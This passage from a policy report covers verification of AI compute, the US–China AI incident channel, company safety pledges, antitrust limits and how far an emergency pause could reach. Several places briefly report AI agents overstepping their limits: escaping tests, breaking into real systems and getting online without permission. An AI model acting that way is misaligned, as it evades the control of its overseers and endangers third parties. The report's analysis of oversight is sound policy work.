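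Sealed records would go further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, proposes taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash for each piece of data, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The operator keeps the data. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the rules without showing them to the auditor. A participant could still secretly train a model inside the building but would find it very hard to get the model out unnoticed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes doing the same for saved copies of a model, so that a developer couldn't swap them afterwards.

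Taps at the edge of a data centre look affordable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that they would cost less than 0.01% of the site's upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much busier links between chips would have to be built up gradually. Trusting the equipment is a harder problem. China would worry that an American-made tap was a spying device, and the United States would worry that a Chinese one ignored some of the traffic. The two countries would have to examine the designs and guard the secure facility together.

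Astral Codex Ten estimates that technology to monitor declared data centres might be ready in one to two years. Baker and colleagues set no date and list unsolved problems in almost every technical layer. The Institute for Progress wants an American consortium to develop prototypes and build one fully verifiable data centre, which would be a better test than more paper designs.

None of these methods helps with a military site that a government refuses to open. Other members could ask for a power meter outside the fence, or agree to leave the site out and plan as though it will keep training. An excluded site with 100,000 chips could finish a 10²⁶ run in 29 days, so the other members would be unwise to rely on a long pause. During a four-day pause it could do about 14% of the run, a risk they might accept in return for stopping everything else.

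## Would the decisive governments and companies take part?

Inspections work only among participants that have agreed to them. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, have so far promised only to set up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. The leading American companies have said much more in favour of cooperation, but almost none of their promises are binding.

### The US–China incident channel

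In May 2026, before the July attack on Hugging Face, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described talks with China about AI guardrails, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was willing to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reported that, before the presidents' September summit, Bessent said officials had discussed a formal way to communicate about dangers such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

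Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The United States and China "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also created a dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet again by November. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's wording, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, is almost the same but uses "AI" instead of "SI".

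SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The choice of term may be only a matter of taste, but "superintelligence" usually means a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an escaped hacking agent could argue that the agent was far below that level.

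Arab48 noted that the fact sheet did not specify how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents it would cover. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the resulting working groups.

Officials were expected to settle the details in November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". That would be useful, but experts can compare test methods over several months, whereas an incident channel needs someone on duty around the clock.

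Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but it covers the countries' whole relationship. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel. The US had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared the next day.

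Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise Bessent described would be considerably wider, but it would not help with a civilian model that escaped from a test.

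| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| May one side warn the other? | Yes, both have agreed to set up a channel |
| Is the channel working? | No public sign of it |
| What counts as an incident? | No published definition |
| Who answers at each end? | Not published |
| How quickly must a warning go out? | No published deadline |
| Must the recipient investigate or pause? | No published duty to do either |
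| Will other countries hear of the warning? | No published rule |

The officials involved may have settled some of this in private, but developers cannot prepare a report for a channel whose rules they have not seen.

The next opportunity is the G20 leaders' summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. The two presidents also have to deal with import duties and the future of their tariff truce, which will compete with the channel for their attention.

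The politics may be harder afterwards. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and they too want tighter controls on technology exports, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The article quotes Han Lin of the Asia Group, a consultancy, who tells American clients with requests for Beijing that the G20 is the "last chance". His advice was for businesses, but the same timing applies to diplomats working on the channel.

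### What Washington wants

Trump is open to some controls on AI. He told CBS in November, "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position" (Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026)). At Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that the technology had harmful elements needing careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

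Bessent said in May that he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He also wanted to take American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world". After Shenzhen, he said that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models.

This position is compatible with a hotline and perhaps with a very short joint pause, which would barely reduce the United States' lead, but much less so with a long pause. It also makes American participation fragile, because Washington would be less willing to talk if China caught up, which is when a pause by the United States alone would delay frontier AI the least.

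A system in which only American officials give orders to American companies, as in the five-country example, would be easier to defend in Washington than a world regulator. But in that example, American officials would have to act once two foreign authorities had confirmed an alert, and Trump might well call that global regulation.

### What Beijing wants

Xi's public statements come closer to describing a linked system. In July he called for laws, technical monitoring, and "early warning and emergency response systems". In September he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and jointly prevent misuse of AI, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

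Supporting joint safety work does not commit China to slowing down. The most direct statement of its position on a slowdown comes from Trump, who wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). In the Foreign Ministry's account of the talks, Xi neither confirmed nor denied this in his remarks on AI. He might have reason to agree, since a long pause at present levels would keep China's developers in second place.

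American chip policy makes cooperation harder. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the damage.

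Chinese companies may also be slow to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told AFP that Chinese labs were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Incidents linked to Chinese companies have already been reported, although some insiders think Chinese models are not yet sophisticated enough to go rogue. In October a group of investigators with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged unintended web browsing, denied deliberate targeting and said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. American security companies have also said that Moonshot AI's Kimi models found ways to get online when they should not have.

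As in the American cases, the Tencent agents were apparently being tested, and outsiders noticed them first. But most publicly known incidents come from American developers. If reporting followed that pattern, the United States would send most of the warnings and China would receive them, which an American official might find hard to defend at home. The exchange would be more even if whoever received a warning had to check for the same fault and reply with the results.

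### Europe, the middle powers and the UN

The EU already accepts that governments should supervise frontier AI, as its laws show. But the leading developers are American and Chinese, so the EU depends on other countries to stop a training run.

Middle powers, countries with influence but no leading AI developer, have other assets. The UK has the AI Security Institute, the Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Malaysia hosts large data centres. Incidents that begin elsewhere also harm these countries. Nothing published about the US–China channel suggests that it would alert Australia to another case like the Medicare intrusion.

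The UN offers wider membership but little speed. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments together, but neither can order a stop. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (2026). The Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China each have a veto. The scientific panel could still help by proposing definitions of an incident that neither government had written.

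### What the companies have offered

Employees of the developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which calls for tools that would make a pause possible, but they signed as individuals and could not commit their employers. Their support still matters because engineers would have to carry out a pause and would be among the first to know if a company was faking one.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

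1. outside evaluators who work inside each developer
2. coordination across the industry on the pace of progress
3. global cooperation

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.

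The first step would do the most for an emergency pause. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June could have read the same alarm as the on-call staff and asked where the agents' traffic was going. To help anyone outside the company, the evaluator would also need permission to warn them; otherwise, the arrangement would only add another reader of the logs.

On 29 September the heads of six American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The controls, auditors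 and board committees all supervise a company from within, and none of them obliges one signatory to warn another or to stop when another does.

#### Do the leaders want to freeze their lead?

People who distrust these proposals suspect that leading companies want rules that keep them ahead. A long slowdown could have that effect even if its supporters are sincere. Suppose outside evaluators, stronger security and on-call staff cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 10% for one that earns $200 million. If everyone also had to stop training runs above a certain size, the smaller company would lose its chance to catch up while spending a larger share of its revenue on these measures.

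The suspicion that leading companies support rules to protect their market share fits an emergency pause less well, because losing four days of training doesn't protect anyone's share. A pause aimed at a particular fault stops whichever companies have that fault, and those with the biggest training runs probably lose most. Suspicion would be reasonable if leading companies chose the trigger themselves, exempted their own internal models or asked for repeated extensions. Governments could reduce the cost to small developers by paying for their evaluators.

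The voluntary pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer suggest that the leading companies might take part, but they don't show that either would pause on an outsider's orders.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hard on competitors that agree to limit what they produce, and they could see a promise among developers to delay their next models as that kind of agreement.

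The agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that barred its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A developer that defended a pact by saying that competition made AI unsafe would be making much the same argument. EU law also forbids such agreements, except those that bring technical or economic progress, share the benefits with consumers and leave enough competition in place.

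The legal risk falls as the arrangement gets narrower:

- **Warning a competitor.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning that agents are escaping through package servers seems to fit, provided it leaves out prices and release dates.
- **Pausing alone after a warning.** A company that decides for itself to stop has not made an agreement.
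- **Pausing together under a contract.** This carries real risk, although a short stop that deals with one named flaw is easier to defend than a shared limit on progress.
- **Obeying a government order.** Companies that stop because the law requires it have not conspired to do so.

Developers that want a contract could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object, but its answer would not prevent a private lawsuit. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An emergency AI pause might qualify, but somebody would have to prepare the agreement before an emergency.

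Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step if companies try to agree on the pace of progress by themselves, but it is a fairly weak excuse for failing to warn one another.

### Crisis first, or small steps first?

Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in March 2026 that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis. The history of other alarm systems gives this some support. Governments wrote the convention on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, rewrote the health regulations after SARS and opened the first hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

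In at least two of these cases, though, much of the work had begun before the crisis made it urgent. The International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases in 1985, the year before Chernobyl, which helps explain how governments finished a convention in five months. WHO's members had asked for a revision of the health regulations in 1995, eight years before the SARS outbreak.

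People who prefer small steps think hotlines, shared definitions and joint exercises can build the trust that binding rules need. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction". Chan thinks a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so small steps may be the only option.

The events of July to November 2026 don't fit either view neatly. The two governments agreed on a channel about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which looks like a response to a crisis. But they had been talking since at least May, so the attack may have only sped up an agreement that was already coming. The attack did not produce a binding international rule. Supporters of the crisis thesis can reply that it was too small, since nobody died and an American company had attacked another, little-known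 company. That may be true, but unless the thesis specifies how bad a crisis has to be, no modest incident can count against it.

Events in September supported the small-steps view, but those in November were disappointing. The Shenzhen meeting was supposed to fill in the channel's details, and neither government has published any. According to Bessent, the meeting did produce a promise about military decisions, which suggests that the two sides can still agree on principles even though the practical arrangements lag behind.

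A crisis can also push countries apart. In November, allegations that Chinese intelligence had targeted the head of Nvidia, which Beijing denies, added to American fears about chips reaching China. An incident in which Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company could have the same effect if Washington didn't know whether the Chinese government had sent them. The two governments would then be trying to invent a procedure for reassuring each other after trust between them had fallen.

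Most likely, binding pause rules will have to wait for a serious scare, and the small steps taken before then will determine whether governments can use it well. As practical next steps, officials could publish three examples of incidents that call for a warning, name a duty office on each side, and hold an exercise simulating an agent from one country accidentally entering the other's electricity network. None of this requires either president to accept a slowdown. If the two governments can't manage these steps by the middle of 2027, there will be much less reason to expect small steps to grow into something larger.

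### If a major power stays out

A linked system could begin without the United States or China, but its capabilities would depend heavily on which one was missing. The shares below come from Epoch AI's estimate of where AI compute has gone since 2022. They are upper limits because they assume every other country joins.

| Who takes part | Share of compute | What a four-day pause could stop |
|---|---|---|
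| The United States and China only | 82% | Nearly all frontier training |
| Everyone except China | 90% | American frontier training; Chinese work continues about seven months behind |
| Everyone except the United States | 28% | Chinese training and work hosted in other members |
| Everyone except both | 18% | Work hosted in members, and foreign models on their markets |

A system without China would still be worth having for short pauses. If a law had allowed it, one American order could have stopped the tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems. Members would lose almost nothing to Chinese competitors during a four-day pause. They could also warn Beijing through the incident channel without asking China to pause.

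A system without the United States could not pause most frontier training. It could still collect reports, because American developers that sell in Europe must already report serious incidents to the EU. With confidentiality arrangements in place, European officials could pass those reports to Britain, Japan or Australia. Members could also tell hospitals and banks to disconnect a dangerous model, and take it off their own markets. An American developer might accept a brief pause to avoid losing those customers, though the White House could equally treat a demand to pause as an attack on American industry.

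In that case, China and the other members would have less reason to pause their own training, since the most advanced work would continue in the United States. But they would have more reason to share warnings, because they would be exposed to accidents there that they could not prevent.
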